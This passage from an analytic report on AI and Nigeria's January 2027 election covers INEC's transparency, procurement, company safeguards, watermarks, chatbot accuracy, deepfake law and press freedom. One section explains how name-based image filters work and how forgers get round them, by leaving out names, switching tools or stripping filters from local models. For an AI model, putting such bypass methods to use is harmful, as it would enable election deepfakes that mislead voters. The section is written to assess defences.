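The commission could also measure officers' attention more directly. Airports insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images to see which security staff notice them. INEC could similarly mix 1,000 pairs of records that it knows belong to different people into the alerts. If officers marked 200 of those pairs as duplicates, INEC would know that they were missing about a fifth of false matches. Officers might also do better if the screen hid the software's similarity score until they had made a first judgment.

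### What INEC should publish

Under its policy of "guided transparency", INEC would withhold technical details for security reasons. The forum wanted INEC to publish the framework and allow independent audits before the vote. These positions are compatible for much of what INEC knows about its software, because many of the facts people want would be of little use to an attacker.

| Information | Use to someone attacking the election | Who should see it |
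|---|---|---|
| Which AI tools INEC uses, why, and who supplies them | Little | Everyone |
| Error rates and audit findings | Little, once INEC has fixed any security flaws | Everyone |
| Who reviews an alert, and how to appeal | None | Everyone |
| The level at which an unusual result sets off an alarm | A forger could keep invented results just below it | Independent auditors |
| Source code | It could reveal weaknesses | Independent auditors |
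| Voters' photographs and fingerprints used in testing | Identity theft | Auditors, within data protection law |
| Passwords and network plans | Direct help with a break-in | Staff who need them and authorised security testers |

INEC could publish much of the information in the first three rows within days. According to International IDEA, Australian government agencies, including the electoral commission, must publish regularly updated statements of which AI tools they use, for what purpose and under what conditions. A similar Nigerian statement might be two pages long. PETAD also requires INEC to publish audit findings regularly, so keeping an entire audit secret would be hard to reconcile with its own policy.

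Atiku wanted political parties' technology representatives to have the same software access as independent experts. That seems unwise, because any party could leak the alarm levels or exploit them. It would be better to let parties suggest auditors and question those auditors about their findings. He also asked INEC how it would ensure that the software did not accept results with errors in one area while delaying results with similar errors elsewhere. An auditor could check this by running the same set of result sheets through the software under different polling-unit names.

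INEC should name the people from the Nigeria Computer Society and the Nigerian Society of Engineers who review its systems, and let them publish their conclusions without needing its permission. In the dispute over the X account in Amupitan's name, an anonymous expert's findings did little to convince sceptics. Six weeks may be too short for a full review of the code, but it is long enough to test the software on a few thousand old result sheets and recheck a sample of deleted registrations.

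Yiaga Africa will face similar questions if it uses AI to check its observers' reports. In October it awarded 13 million naira to a team called Pawavox for Election GPT, a proposed tool that would help verify such reports and flag suspicious media for human review, according to EconoTimes' *Nigeria’s INEC Sets Human Checks for Election AI Ahead of 2027 Vote* (2026). If the tool affects Yiaga Africa's parallel count, the group should publish the tool's error rate as well.

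### Suppliers and responsibility

The forum also asked INEC to buy technology openly and hold vendors to account. As written, INEC's policy meets much of this request. It requires strict compliance with the Public Procurement Act, and contracts must provide for technical support, audits and the transfer of intellectual property to INEC. INEC should therefore own the source code of software written for it, so trade secrets would be a poor reason for a supplier to refuse an audit. PETAD also permits licensed products, which are harder to deal with because INEC may have no right to show their code to anyone. INEC should settle whether it has that right before it signs a contract.

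The late timetable makes open purchasing harder. Peoples Gazette (2026) reported that INEC's technology team had already engaged manufacturers while the commission was waiting for the full release of its funds. Starting early is understandable when equipment takes months to arrive, but early private talks can give one company an advantage. INEC should therefore publish its tender notices, the winning prices and the reasons for any purchase made without open bidding.

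PETAD limits INEC to licensed, top-tier equipment makers, which is in tension with its preference for home-grown technology. The forum's participants shared that preference and warned against "passive dependence on external vendors". INEC hopes its AI Division will eventually build more systems itself. That would reduce disputes over suppliers' secrets, but it would make outside audits even more important, since INEC would be checking its own work.

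PETAD holds everyone who operates INEC's technology accountable for their actions, but it does not specify what a supplier owes if its software fails. *'Who Is Accountable When They Cause Harm'* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that a professor at a summit in Ghana in September urged African states to establish who bears responsibility when AI damages an election. INEC could do some of this by contract, requiring a supplier to meet a stated error rate on Nigerian faces and handwriting, to report any fault within a day and to pay damages for hiding one.

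Damages would be useful mainly for making suppliers test their products properly before election day, since they could not restore a lost vote. INEC would still be responsible, because it chooses the software and decides how much time its officers have to question the software's output.

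## What technology companies have promised and can do

Microsoft made the most specific promise of any technology company at the October forum. Dave Leichtman, its senior director of global elections, said it would load INEC's final list of candidates into its systems so that nobody could use its AI to make "unrealistic images of candidates", allAfrica reported. He presumably meant images of things that never happened, rather than images that look fake. The Sun described a broader restriction, on generating images of the people listed. That version would stop a candidate for a state assembly from using Microsoft's tools to make a cheap campaign poster of himself. Microsoft does not seem to have said which version it means, or whether the list is now in its systems.

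### How such a block works

Microsoft has not explained its method, but such filters usually start by comparing the words of each request with a list of names. If someone types "Peter Obi counting dollars in a hotel room", the program finds "Peter Obi" and refuses. To catch misspellings, engineers can use the edit distance, which is the smallest number of letters added, removed or changed to turn one word into another. "Tinibu" is one edit from "Tinubu", so a filter that tolerates one wrong letter would catch it. But "Oba", the title of a Yoruba king, is also one edit from "Obi", so the same filter would refuse requests for pictures of traditional rulers. A language model that reads the whole request should make fewer such mistakes, and could also recognise Tinubu from his title "Jagaban".

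The list of candidates is probably long. INEC's nomination portal had processed more than 15,000 nominations by October, according to allAfrica. Many Nigerians share a name with a candidate, so a request for a birthday picture of an uncle called Musa Ibrahim might be wrongly refused.

Software can also check faces, both in photographs that users upload for editing and in finished images before anyone sees them. It would compare each face with reference photographs, much as ABIS does with voters. This would catch a user who uploads a picture of Obi and asks for a bundle of cash in his hand without naming him. But it requires photographs of the candidates, and press reports mention only a list. False matches would also add up across 15,000 candidates. If the software wrongly matched one pair of strangers in a million, an invented face would have about a 1.5% chance of matching some candidate.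 As with ABIS, the chance could be higher for Nigerian faces.

### What it would miss

Seven widely reported fakes that Nigerians saw between March 2024 and June 2026 give a rough idea of how much the block would prevent. Only one, the picture of Obi having tea with Sani Abacha, was an AI-generated image of someone now standing for election. Microsoft could have blocked even that picture only if its maker had used Microsoft's software.

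If Microsoft refuses a forger's request, the forger can try another company's tool. Forgers can also download a model and run it on their own computers, where no company sees their requests and they can remove any filter that came with the model.

The list also leaves out Amupitan, the national commissioners and the returning officers, because they are not candidates. A fake picture of a returning officer taking money could do as much harm in January as one of a politician. Leichtman told the forum that Microsoft's existing commitments cover election officials as well as candidates, so INEC could reasonably ask the company to add its commissioners' names and photographs.

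Where a block applies, it can work well. In early 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tried to make misleading pictures about the American election with four image generators. Microsoft's Image Creator and ChatGPT Plus blocked every request for a picture of a candidate. But the four tools together produced misleading images in 41% of the tests, and were most likely to do so when the request was for a scene of fraud, such as ballots in a rubbish bin. A Nigerian forger could likewise request a picture of thumb-printed ballot papers in the back of a van without naming anyone.

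Voice cloning has to be blocked separately from images. The same group tested six voice-cloning tools later in 2024 and got a convincing clone of a politician's voice in 80% of 240 attempts. ElevenLabs, whose tool was among the six, blocked clones of American and British politicians but not of politicians from the European Union. This suggests that a politician's protection depends partly on whether anyone has given the company their name. Since cloned voices are cheap to make and hard to recognise, INEC would probably gain more from sending its list to voice-cloning companies than from Microsoft's promise about images.

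Any block will also stop some harmless uses. A cartoonist who asks for Tinubu riding a giant fuel pump would probably get the same refusal as a forger, because the program can't reliably distinguish their purposes. Microsoft could reduce this problem by allowing obvious drawings and refusing images that look like photographs. If its engineers took the promise to prevent "unrealistic" images literally, they would refuse the drawings and allow the images that look like photographs.

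### Labels, watermarks and provenance records

Companies also mark AI-made content so that people can recognise it later. They put these marks in different places, and the placement largely determines whether a mark reaches a voter on WhatsApp.

| Mark | What it attaches | Who can read it | After a screenshot | After forwarding on WhatsApp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform label | A notice beside the post | Anyone viewing it on that platform | Lost if cropped out | Usually lost if someone forwards the file itself |
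| Visible logo | A mark in the picture | Anyone | Usually survives | Usually survives |
| C2PA record | A signed history in the file | Anyone with suitable software | Lost | Usually lost |
| SynthID watermark | A hidden pattern in the image, video or sound | Anyone with access to Google's detector | Usually survives | Usually survives, but may weaken |

C2PA is a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, whose members include Adobe, Microsoft and Google. Software that follows the standard records which tool made a video and when, adds a hash of the content, and signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature and recalculate the hash. If the new hash differs from the recorded one, someone has changed the video since the software signed it.

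A valid record shows who signed the file, but not whether the scene in it happened. A missing record shows almost nothing, because most genuine videos have none either. A screenshot creates a new file without the original's history, and WhatsApp normally compresses pictures and videos and removes the record. Sending the file as a document preserves the record, but few people forward rumours that way.

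Google's SynthID watermark consists of tiny changes to pixels or sound that people don't notice but a trained detector can find. Because the pattern runs through the content, cropping or compressing a picture doesn't usually remove it. Determined forgers can still weaken or erase such watermarks, for example by having another AI model redraw the picture. Watermarks also can't help detect a voice cloned by software that never added one.

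If INEC's monitoring desk finds a SynthID watermark in a clip or photograph, it has good evidence that someone used Google's AI, and probably better evidence than a detector's score. The desk can conclude little from the absence of a watermark. Even a watermark doesn't prove that the content is fabricated, because a campaign may have used AI only to brighten a genuine photograph.

### How reliably platforms label AI content

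TikTok (2026) states that people and its software have attached AI labels to more than 3 billion videos. The company requires a label on all realistic AI-made content. Creators can switch the label on, and TikTok also looks for C2PA records and invisible watermarks. The total doesn't show what share of AI videos have a label, because nobody knows how many have none.

In independent tests in late 2025, platforms failed to label most AI-made content. The *Washington Post* uploaded a video made with OpenAI's Sora, with its C2PA record intact, to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, in a notice in the description, where few people look. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, published 516 AI-made posts on several platforms, which labelled only about 30% of them. These tests are a year old, and the companies may have improved since. But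 the testers did not try to hide where their material came from, as a political forger surely would.

Patchy labelling makes an unlabelled video only slightly more trustworthy. Suppose 100 of 1,000 political videos are AI-made and the platform labels 30 of them. Of the 970 unlabelled videos, 70 are AI-made, or 7.2%, compared with 10% of all the videos. If the platform labelled 95 of the 100, only 5 of the 905 unlabelled videos would be AI-made, or about 0.6%, and the lack of a label would be useful evidence that a video is real.

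Parties also have a reason not to label AI-made media. Leichtman cited American research suggesting that voters may trust candidates less when they know those candidates have shared it. He meant this as a warning to politicians, but some may instead conclude that they should use AI without admitting it.

### What companies have announced for Nigeria

| Company | Announced for the 2027 elections | Named among the forum's supporters |
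|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Image block; staff for a local situation room, if invited | Yes |
| TikTok | Election Centre with INEC; Nigerian taskforce; videos by Dubawa; training for journalists | Yes |
| Google | Support for INEC; work on understanding Nigerian expressions | Yes |
| Meta | Support for INEC; partner in an AI hackathon | No |
| X | Nothing specific that is readily apparent | No |
| OpenAI | Nothing specific that is readily apparent | No |

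allAfrica's list of the forum's supporters does not include Meta, X or OpenAI, though they may still have sent people to listen. Meta's absence is the most serious because it owns Facebook and WhatsApp. *Meta, Google, Microsoft to support INEC in tackling false claims* (Suleiman, 2026) reported later in October that Meta had pledged to support the commission, but a pledge of support is much vaguer than a promise to do a specific thing by a set date.

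On 16 November TikTok announced measures including an in-app Election Centre, developed with INEC, where users can find voting procedures, allAfrica reported. Dubawa is supplying videos on how to spot manipulated content. TikTok has also formed a taskforce from its cybersecurity, misinformation and integrity teams. Precious (2026) reported in *2027 elections* that TikTok and the NUJ, the journalists' union, had trained more than 300 journalists.

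An Election Centre is useful only to people who can open the app. In October, users in parts of northern Nigeria had trouble reaching TikTok. The company said it had not imposed the restriction, and civil society groups asked the federal government to investigate, according to allAfrica. If this happened again on the eve of the vote, some voters would lose access to TikTok's corrections, while fakes already copied to WhatsApp would keep spreading.

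#### Political advertising

TikTok bans paid political advertising, including payments to creators for promoting a politician or party. Before Tanzania's 2025 election, TikTok (2025) said it makes an exception for electoral bodies, which may buy advertisements telling people how to register and vote. INEC could presumably use the same exception to correct a false notice that the election had been postponed.

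TikTok's ban on political advertising is hard to enforce. In October 2024 the campaign group Global Witness submitted eight advertisements with false claims about the American election to several platforms, and withdrew them before publication. TikTok approved four and Facebook approved one. A Nigerian campaign can also bypass the advertising system by paying an influencer in cash to present her praise as her own opinion.

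#### Impersonation and languages

TikTok's general rules are fairly strong on impersonation. The company bans accounts that deceive people by posing as a politician or news publisher. It also removes harmful AI content, such as fake endorsements by public figures, even if the content carries an AI label. These rules would cover a cloned voice announcing that a candidate had defected, if a moderator or program understood what the voice was saying.

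Adewolu Adene, Google's head of government affairs for West Africa, told the forum that the company lacked enough training data in Nigerian languages and that it would be "deceitful" to claim it had a perfect solution. He said YouTube receives about 500 hours of video a minute, or 720,000 hours a day. Watching all of it would take 90,000 people working eight-hour days. Google therefore has to rely heavily on software, which gives a viewer who speaks only Kanuri less protection than one who watches in English.

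Before Kenya's 2022 election, Global Witness and the legal group Foxglove submitted advertisements to Facebook that called for ethnic violence, and Facebook approved them in both Swahili and English. Software has become much better at understanding African languages in the four years since, but Facebook's approval of the English advertisements suggests that translation was not its only problem.

#### Response times

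None of these companies seems to have promised to act on reports about the Nigerian vote within a fixed number of hours. Adene said that a report to YouTube leads to a review, not automatic removal. This is sensible, because otherwise a party could silence an opponent by organising mass complaints. But INEC still does not know how long it would wait for a decision on the night of 15 January.

TikTok's past figures are the closest thing to a track record. It removed 4,021,252 videos in Nigeria in the last quarter of 2025, 98.4% of them within 24 hours of posting, according to Brand Spur's *TikTok Continues To Strengthen Safety Measures In Nigeria* (2026). About 64,000 stayed up longer. The figures cover every kind of violation, from nudity to scams, and exclude any video that TikTok never caught. A fake postponement notice could do all its damage within 24 hours, so the number of views before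 removal would be more informative.

Outsiders have little access to such data. Nigerian regulators who met in Lagos to discuss the elections treated access to platform data as a separate challenge, according to Media Rights Agenda's *Lagos Meeting of Nigerian Regulators on Information Integrity* (2026). INEC and the fact-checkers could collect some of it by recording when they report each clip, how many views it has at that point, and when the company acts. Even 50 such reports from December would show which companies to press before the vote.

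Microsoft's offer to send someone to a local situation room could also save time, and INEC or Yiaga Africa should accept it if they have not already. But few Nigerian rumours spread on Microsoft's products, so someone from Meta with the authority to act on a Facebook post would be more useful.

The hackathon that INEC launched with Meta, Google, Microsoft and Rise Networks will probably come too late to help with January's presidential election. The final is in Lagos on 16 December, and the selected projects will receive technical support afterwards (Suleiman, 2026, *INEC, Meta, Google, Microsoft, Rise Networks launch AI hackathon*). The month between the final and the election is too short for the pilot that PETAD requires, so INEC should not rush a winning entry into service.

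### How companies kept earlier promises

Leichtman told the forum that technology companies had agreed in 2024 to remove content that used a candidate's or election official's likeness without permission, and that "all the platforms" had signed. He was describing the Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections. Twenty companies, including Microsoft, Google, Meta, TikTok, X and OpenAI, signed it at the Munich Security Conference in February 2024.

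His description makes the accord sound stronger than it is. The signatories pledged to seek to "appropriately address" deceptive AI election content that they detected, which could mean removing it or adding context. The wording covers content intended for public distribution, so it does little about a voice note in a family WhatsApp group. Telegram, where the fake newsreader's report about Yelwata circulated, did not sign.

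Leichtman also said that the companies had kept the commitment for two and a half years. This is a signatory's judgment of its own conduct, and the accord set up no independent body to check it. The Brennan Center, an American legal institute, reviewed the companies' progress in early 2025 and credited some with real work, but it criticised the lack of accountability and the uneven detail in their disclosures. Outsiders therefore cannot confirm Leichtman's claim, and nobody seems to have audited how the accord worked in Nigeria.

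The later conduct of two signatories, OpenAI and X, gives more reason for doubt. OpenAI estimated that ChatGPT refused more than 250,000 requests for images of the main American candidates in the month before the 2024 election. But in March 2025 it relaxed its rules to allow images of adult public figures, who could ask to opt out. In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, the chatbot available on X, after people used it to make sexual images of real women. Women standing for office in Nigeria have good reason to want a clear promise from X, but it does not appear to have made one.

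Companies also made promises for Nigeria's last general election. In *How Meta is Preparing for Nigeria’s 2023 General Elections*, Ikenze (2023) announced an operations centre that would identify threats in real time. TikTok (2023) said it worked with the National Orientation Agency, a government information body, and included reports from the fact-checkers Africa Check in an election hub. A source in Bukola Adebayo's *Nigeria's social media fact-checkers fight fake news as vote nears* complained that Twitter, now X, had no dedicated team for the vote. The spliced recording that appeared to show Atiku plotting to rig the election still spread on its eve. These measures may have stopped other fakes, but the companies have published too little for anyone to tell.

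### What chatbots tell voters

Some voters will ask a chatbot about the election before they look at INEC's website. Leichtman said that Microsoft's AI would treat INEC as the authority on when, where and how to vote, and would describe candidates and compare their positions without recommending one.

In August, Whitehead (2026) reported in *Inconsistent AI Chatbot Responses on African Politics Risk Eroding Trust* that governance experts had warned that leading chatbots give inconsistent answers on politically sensitive African subjects. Some inconsistency is harmless. A chatbot chooses its words partly at random, so two fair summaries of Obi's economic policy will differ. It is more serious when a chatbot gives two voters conflicting answers about whether a court has disqualified a candidate, because at least one of them has been misinformed.

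Even a fairly accurate chatbot would often contradict itself. If it gives the correct answer to a question 90% of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise, two voters who ask separately will get conflicting answers 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). If those voters support different parties, each may suspect that the company programmed the chatbot to favour the other side.

Chatbots could, for example, give voters the wrong election date. INEC first scheduled the presidential vote for 20 February 2027 and later moved it to 16 January. A chatbot that relies on its training data or an old article could give the February date, and a voter who believed it would arrive five weeks late. A chatbot that searches INEC's current timetable should avoid this mistake.

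In 2023 the research groups AI Forensics and AlgorithmWatch asked Microsoft's chatbot, now called Copilot, about elections in Switzerland and two German states, and found factual errors in nearly a third of the answers. Models have become far more accurate since, so that figure is a poor guide to the error rate in January, but the study shows why a promise to use official sources needs testing.

Avoiding recommendations may be difficult. In October 2025 the Dutch data protection authority gave four chatbots the views of imaginary voters and asked which party suited each one. In more than 56% of cases the answer was one of the same two parties, whatever the voter's views. A chatbot that refuses to recommend a candidate could still steer voters by describing one candidate's policies in more detail than another's. This could easily happen in Nigeria, where much more has been written about Tinubu,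 Atiku and Obi than about minor-party candidates.

Yiaga Africa or a university could test the main chatbots within a week. It might choose 40 factual questions, such as what a voter should do if BVAS rejects her fingerprint, and ask each one ten times in English, Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo and Pidgin. Each chatbot would give 2,000 answers, which would take about 33 hours to check against INEC's rules at one minute each. The companies would still have time to correct the worst mistakes before the election.

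## Law, party conduct and public correction

Someone who faked a commissioner's voice to announce that the presidential vote had been moved would probably break Nigerian law. The main electoral offences do not mention AI, but most of them depend on what a person did, whatever tool they used. Proving the offence before the polls close would be much harder.

### What the Electoral Act covers

Section 127 of the Electoral Act bans people from publishing a claim that a candidate has withdrawn if they know it is false or do not care whether it is true. This would cover a cloned voice of a state assembly candidate announcing their withdrawal. The section also bans publishing a false statement about a candidate's character or conduct to influence the vote, without reasonable grounds for believing it. This would cover the 2023 recording in which Atiku seemed to plan rigging.

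The maximum penalty is six months in prison, a fine of 200,000 naira (about $150), or both. INEC's *Electoral Offences and Penalties* (2019) lists a maximum fine of 100,000 naira for the same offence under the 2010 Act, worth more than $600 in 2010. The fine has shrunk in real terms while fakes have become easier to make. A presidential candidate may legally spend up to 10 billion naira on a campaign, so only the prison term is likely to deter anyone.

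The postponement recording is not about a candidate, so section 127 does not apply. The Act's impersonation offence covers only people who register or vote in someone else's name. Lawmakers made it a crime to publish falsehoods that stop people registering, but created no equivalent offence for falsehoods about the date of the vote. A prosecutor would have to use section 132, which punishes anyone who uses "a fraudulent device or contrivance" to impede or prevent a person's vote. A cloned voice seems to fit that description, though the court might want testimony from a voter who stayed at home because of it.

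Other sections could apply to other kinds of fakes. The ban on knowingly publishing a false result, which carries four years in prison, would cover an invented declaration. Campaigning on religious or tribal grounds can cost a party up to 50 million naira. Section 100 bans print and electronic media from carrying material that promotes or opposes a candidate on polling day or in the 24 hours before it. This ban would apply to true stories as well as false ones, so a prosecutor would not have to prove that the material was false. It may therefore be the simplest charge against someone who spreads a fake attack on a candidate on the eve of the vote, if a court accepts that WhatsApp is electronic media.

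INEC's own lawyers, or lawyers it appoints, must prosecute offences under the Act. In the weeks after an election, they may also be defending INEC against petitions from losing candidates, so they are unlikely to prioritise cases about fake recordings.

### Cybercrime and data protection

The Cybercrimes Act of 2015, which the National Assembly amended in 2024, carries heavier penalties. Its best-known offence is in section 24. The current wording, given in *Journalists and media workers* by the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA), covers online messages that are pornographic, or that the sender knows to be false and sends to cause "a breakdown of law and order" or threaten life. The maximum penalty is three years in prison, a fine of 7 million naira, or both.

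This section of the law could apply to fakes like the AI newsreader who told people in Yelwata that soldiers were guarding cattle. It would be harder to apply to the postponement recording, because its maker could say that he wanted to lower turnout, not cause a riot.

The same Act bans fraudulent impersonation intended to gain an advantage or disadvantage someone. *Revisiting the Cybercrimes* (2024), a paper by the law firm Perchstone & Graeys, argues that this ban already covers deepfakes, although lawmakers wrote it before they were common. That seems right for a cloned voice. The offence carries up to five years in prison, and prosecutors would not need to prove intent to cause disorder. The Act also bans computer-related forgery, which covers altering data so that people will treat it as genuine.

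| Offence | What the prosecutor must prove | Penalty | Does it cover the postponement recording? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statement about a candidate (Electoral Act, s. 127) | A false withdrawal claim, made knowingly or recklessly, or a false and groundless claim about conduct | Up to 200,000 naira, six months, or both | No |
| Obstructing a vote (Electoral Act, s. 132) | A fraudulent device impeded or prevented someone's vote | 2 million naira or three years | Probably |
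| False online message (Cybercrimes Act, s. 24) | The sender knew it was false and meant to cause disorder or threaten life | Up to 7 million naira, three years, or both | Only with proof of that purpose |
| Impersonation (Cybercrimes Act, s. 22) | Fraudulent imitation, meant to bring an advantage or cause a disadvantage | Up to 7 million naira, five years, or both | Probably |

Nigerian courts do not seem to have convicted anyone of these offences for an election deepfake, so nobody knows how judges would interpret them.

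Data protection law is a weaker tool against deepfakes. The Nigeria Data Protection Act of 2023 gives extra protection to biometric data, which can include a voice once software has turned it into numbers that identify the speaker. A company that cloned a commissioner's voice without a lawful reason could face a penalty of 10 million naira or 2% of its annual revenue, whichever is greater. The regulator is willing to act against large companies, and in 2025 it fined Meta $32.8 million over its handling of Nigerians' data. But it does not appear to have used the Act against anyone for a deepfake, and an investigation into an anonymous individual would take far longer than an election.

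The National Assembly has also been considering a Digital Economy and E-Governance Bill, according to the legal publisher Chambers. The bill does not seem to have become law, and even if lawmakers passed it this month, regulators would have little time to prepare for January. Chambers also describes an existing code with measures against online disinformation.

### The first 48 hours

If the recording appeared on the evening of Friday 15 January, INEC could deny it within minutes. The police could start looking for its maker, and phone records would help. *The Cyber Crimes (Prohibition, Prevention, Etc.) (Amendment) Act 2024* (2024), by the Lagos law firm Templars, notes that service providers must keep certain traffic data and subscriber information for two years. But someone who received the recording can usually identify only the person who sent it. The police might work back through a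 dozen people who believed it was real, then lose the trail at a phone registered in a stranger's name.

Voting would have ended on Saturday, and the authorities might have made an arrest by Sunday evening. The constitution generally requires them to bring a suspect to court within a day or two, but courts rarely sit at weekends, so a judge would probably not hear the case before Monday.

A conviction would take much longer and might never come. The consultant behind the fake Biden call in New Hampshire admitted commissioning it, so prosecutors did not have to prove who was responsible, which would be the hardest part of the Nigerian case. But in June 2025, 17 months after the call, a jury acquitted him of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. The federal communications regulator had separately fined him $6 million. Punishment after the vote may deter future forgers, but it cannot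 help people who missed their chance to vote because of a fake.

Arresting the wrong person could also make matters worse. *Nigeria Police Target AI Fakes Before Vote* (Ncube, 2026) reports that the police have raided phone farms, where operators run many phones at once, and that they claim their tools detect deepfakes with 99% accuracy. Even at that accuracy, if one clip in a hundred were fake, half of the flagged clips would be genuine, so a flag is poor grounds for detaining anyone.

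### The free-speech objection

Critics of these laws mainly object that officials have used laws against false messages to jail people whose reports embarrassed them, and there are documented cases of this.

Section 24 originally banned "grossly offensive" messages, and false ones sent to cause annoyance, insult or "needless anxiety". According to Templars, critics said these words were so vague that the police could choose whom to arrest. Nigeria's Court of Appeal rejected a challenge, holding that the section was clear enough and that the limit on speech was necessary in a democracy.

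The ECOWAS Court of Justice, which hears human rights cases against West African governments, disagreed. In its first judgment on section 24, in July 2020, the court ordered Nigeria to repeal or amend it (*Laws and Rights Awareness Initiatives v. Federal Republic of Nigeria*, reported in 2022). *ECOWAS court orders Nigeria to align its cybercrime law*, by the regional press freedom group MFWA, describes another ruling, from March 2022, in a case brought by the rights group SERAP. The court held that section 24 was inconsistent with the rights to free expression in the African Charter and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights.

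Nigeria narrowed the section in February 2024, more than three and a half years after the first order. Templars welcomed the change because a true message that isn't pornographic can no longer be an offence under section 24. But it noted that the Act does not define "breakdown of law and order". allAfrica reported that SERAP and the editors' guild made the same complaint. Soyele reports in *SERAP Drags FG, States To ECOWAS Court Over Legality Of Cybercrimes Act* that SERAP has since challenged the amended law too. The court does not appear to have ruled on that case.

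The amendment has not ended prosecutions of journalists under the Act. The Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ), a New York press freedom group, counted at least 25 journalists prosecuted before the amendment and five after it (*3 Nigerian journalists detained on cybercrime allegations despite reform*, 2025). CPJ's *Friday James Alefia* describes a sixth, who had reported allegations of extortion and electoral fraud against a lawmaker. A court sent him to prison in November 2025 to await his next hearing.

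Two more cases reached court this autumn. On 10 November a judge in Abuja sent Daniel Ojukwu, a reporter at the Foundation for Investigative Journalism (FIJ), to Kuje prison on 12 counts, including cybercrime and criminal defamation, according to allAfrica's *Nigerian Court Detains Journalist Daniel Ojukwu On Cybercrime Charges* (2026). He pleaded not guilty. According to Shibayan's *Nigerian court orders journalist kept in custody over report* (2026), the charges concern a report about the alleged mismanagement of 147 million naira involving a senior official. The police filed the charges in September 2024, but FIJ's lawyer said the organisation learned of them only when Ojukwu was detained. On 1 December the court sent FIJ's founder, Fisayo Soyombo, to the same prison, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria Remands FIJ Founder Fisayo Soyombo As Reporter Daniel Ojukwu Remains Detained* (2026).

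FIJ, one of the few newsrooms that have examined such recordings, tested the one of Obi and Bishop Oyedepo in 2023. Its founder is in prison as Nigeria goes into the election. In November the head of the police, Olatunji Disu, praised the fact-checkers at Dubawa for exposing AI disinformation, allAfrica reported, but the office he now leads is prosecuting the FIJ journalists.

The timing of such arrests matters as much as the verdict. By 1 December Ojukwu had spent three weeks in prison without a conviction. A reporter jailed for the same length of time from 16 January would be released on 6 February, the day of the governorship elections. Babatunde (2026) argues in *The scary criminalisation of Freedom of Expression in West Africa* that people cannot hold leaders to account if they must first weigh the risk of being detained by police.

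Deepfakes add a new version of this risk. If a reporter published a genuine recording of an official arranging to change a result, the official could call it an AI clone and ask the police to arrest the reporter, who might then be in custody during the election.

### A narrower rule

Supporters of regulation can reply that a law against impersonation need not cover criticism. It could apply only when someone knowingly makes or publishes a realistic imitation of an election official or candidate and intends voters to believe it is real. It could exempt obvious satire, news reports about fakes, and people who forward fakes in good faith. Such a law would not have covered Ojukwu's report, which did not imitate anyone.

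This is a good answer to the complaint about vague wording. It would also be better than using section 127, under which a person who forwards a false withdrawal notice without checking it could be guilty of recklessness. But narrow wording does less to prevent wrongful arrests, because the police can detain someone long before a judge decides whether the recording is fake. Any new rule should require evidence beyond a detector's score, and a quick bail hearing.

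Such a rule is also hard to draft. In 2024 California passed a law against deceptive election deepfakes that required labels even on parody, and a federal judge struck it down in 2025 for violating free speech. American courts protect political speech more strongly than most, so a Nigerian court might accept a similar law.

For January, the realistic choice is among existing offences. INEC and the police would do the least harm by applying the rules on impersonation and obstructing a vote to people who make deceptive fakes, and by not using section 24. The information minister, Mohammed Idris, said in a November speech that responses to misinformation must be "lawful, proportionate and respectful of fundamental rights", allAfrica reported. Releasing the two journalists on bail would make his statement more credible.

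### The measures outside the law

The October forum and INEC also proposed several measures that need no prosecutor. None of them appears to be fully in place.

| Measure | Status on 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI code of conduct for parties and candidates | No party has announced that it has signed |
| Electoral Information Integrity Coalition | INEC has proposed it but not announced a launch |
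| Forensics desks in newsrooms | The forum recommended them; no national network is apparent |
| INEC's disinformation monitor | In development, with no launch announced |
| AskINEC chatbot | INEC has put a demonstration version online |
| West African guidelines on AI in elections | ECOWAS has promised them but does not seem to have published them |

#### The party code

Press reports of the communiqué do not give any terms for the code. A useful code would commit parties not to make deceptive imitations of opponents or officials, to label realistic AI content, and to publicly withdraw any fake that one of their accounts shares. It should also cover paid influencers, because a party could otherwise avoid these rules by paying someone else to spread fakes.

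Europe's experience suggests that signing a code of conduct achieves little on its own. Before the 2024 European Parliament election, the main European party groups signed a code that included promises about deceptive AI content. The research group AI Forensics found 51 AI-made images in French campaigns that year, none labelled. Some came from the National Rally, whose European group had signed the code.

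INEC could make some of these promises binding. Section 99 of the Electoral Act requires parties and candidates to campaign under rules that INEC sets, and the commission has already issued its *Regulations and Guidelines for Political Parties, 2026* (2026). However, section 99 imposes fines only for breaking its own rules on media time. For other breaches, INEC would have to rely mostly on publicly naming the offenders, and many Nigerians would suspect it of choosing them unfairly.

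Tinubu, Atiku and Obi could agree now that if someone fakes an announcement cancelling or postponing the vote, all three will tell their supporters within an hour that it is going ahead. That clause could help even if the parties kept no other. Each candidate would have a selfish reason to honour it, since none of them would know whose voters were staying at home. An Obi supporter who thinks INEC is biased may also believe Obi more readily than the commission.

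#### The coalition and newsroom desks

In early November, about three weeks after the forum, Amupitan was still saying Nigeria "urgently requires" a coordinated system for verifying evidence and escalating incidents. That suggests INEC's proposed coalition was not yet working. Later that month, INEC said it was strengthening cooperation with fact-checkers, which is helpful but much less specific.

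The coalition can be useful in January without a secretariat, but it needs a list of people who will answer the phone all night on 15 January and an agreement on who may confirm that an announcement is genuine. Telecommunications companies would be its most valuable members because they can send text messages to people who never see a fact-checker's website.

Most newsrooms could not staff their own forensics desk, and many would not need to if they shared one. A shared desk could obtain the earliest copy of a recording, look for its original, contact the supposed speaker and send its notes to every member. It should also publish the notes so that readers can check its verdict. The Nigerian Fact-checkers' Coalition already works this way during state elections, so funding more staff for it would probably achieve more in six weeks than opening twenty small desks.

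#### The monitor and the chatbot

INEC's planned Disinformation Detection Platform would alert fact-checkers and observers and show managers which false stories are spreading, according to International IDEA's case study. It could help staff notice the postponement recording on X or TikTok before anyone phones INEC. It could not read encrypted WhatsApp messages, and it would be alarming if INEC tried to make it do so. INEC instead needs WhatsApp users to send it what they receive.

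AskINEC finds relevant passages in its approved documents and writes an answer from them, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. This makes invented answers less likely, but staff must keep the documents current. If INEC postponed voting in a flooded state and nobody added the notice, the chatbot would send people to closed polling units.

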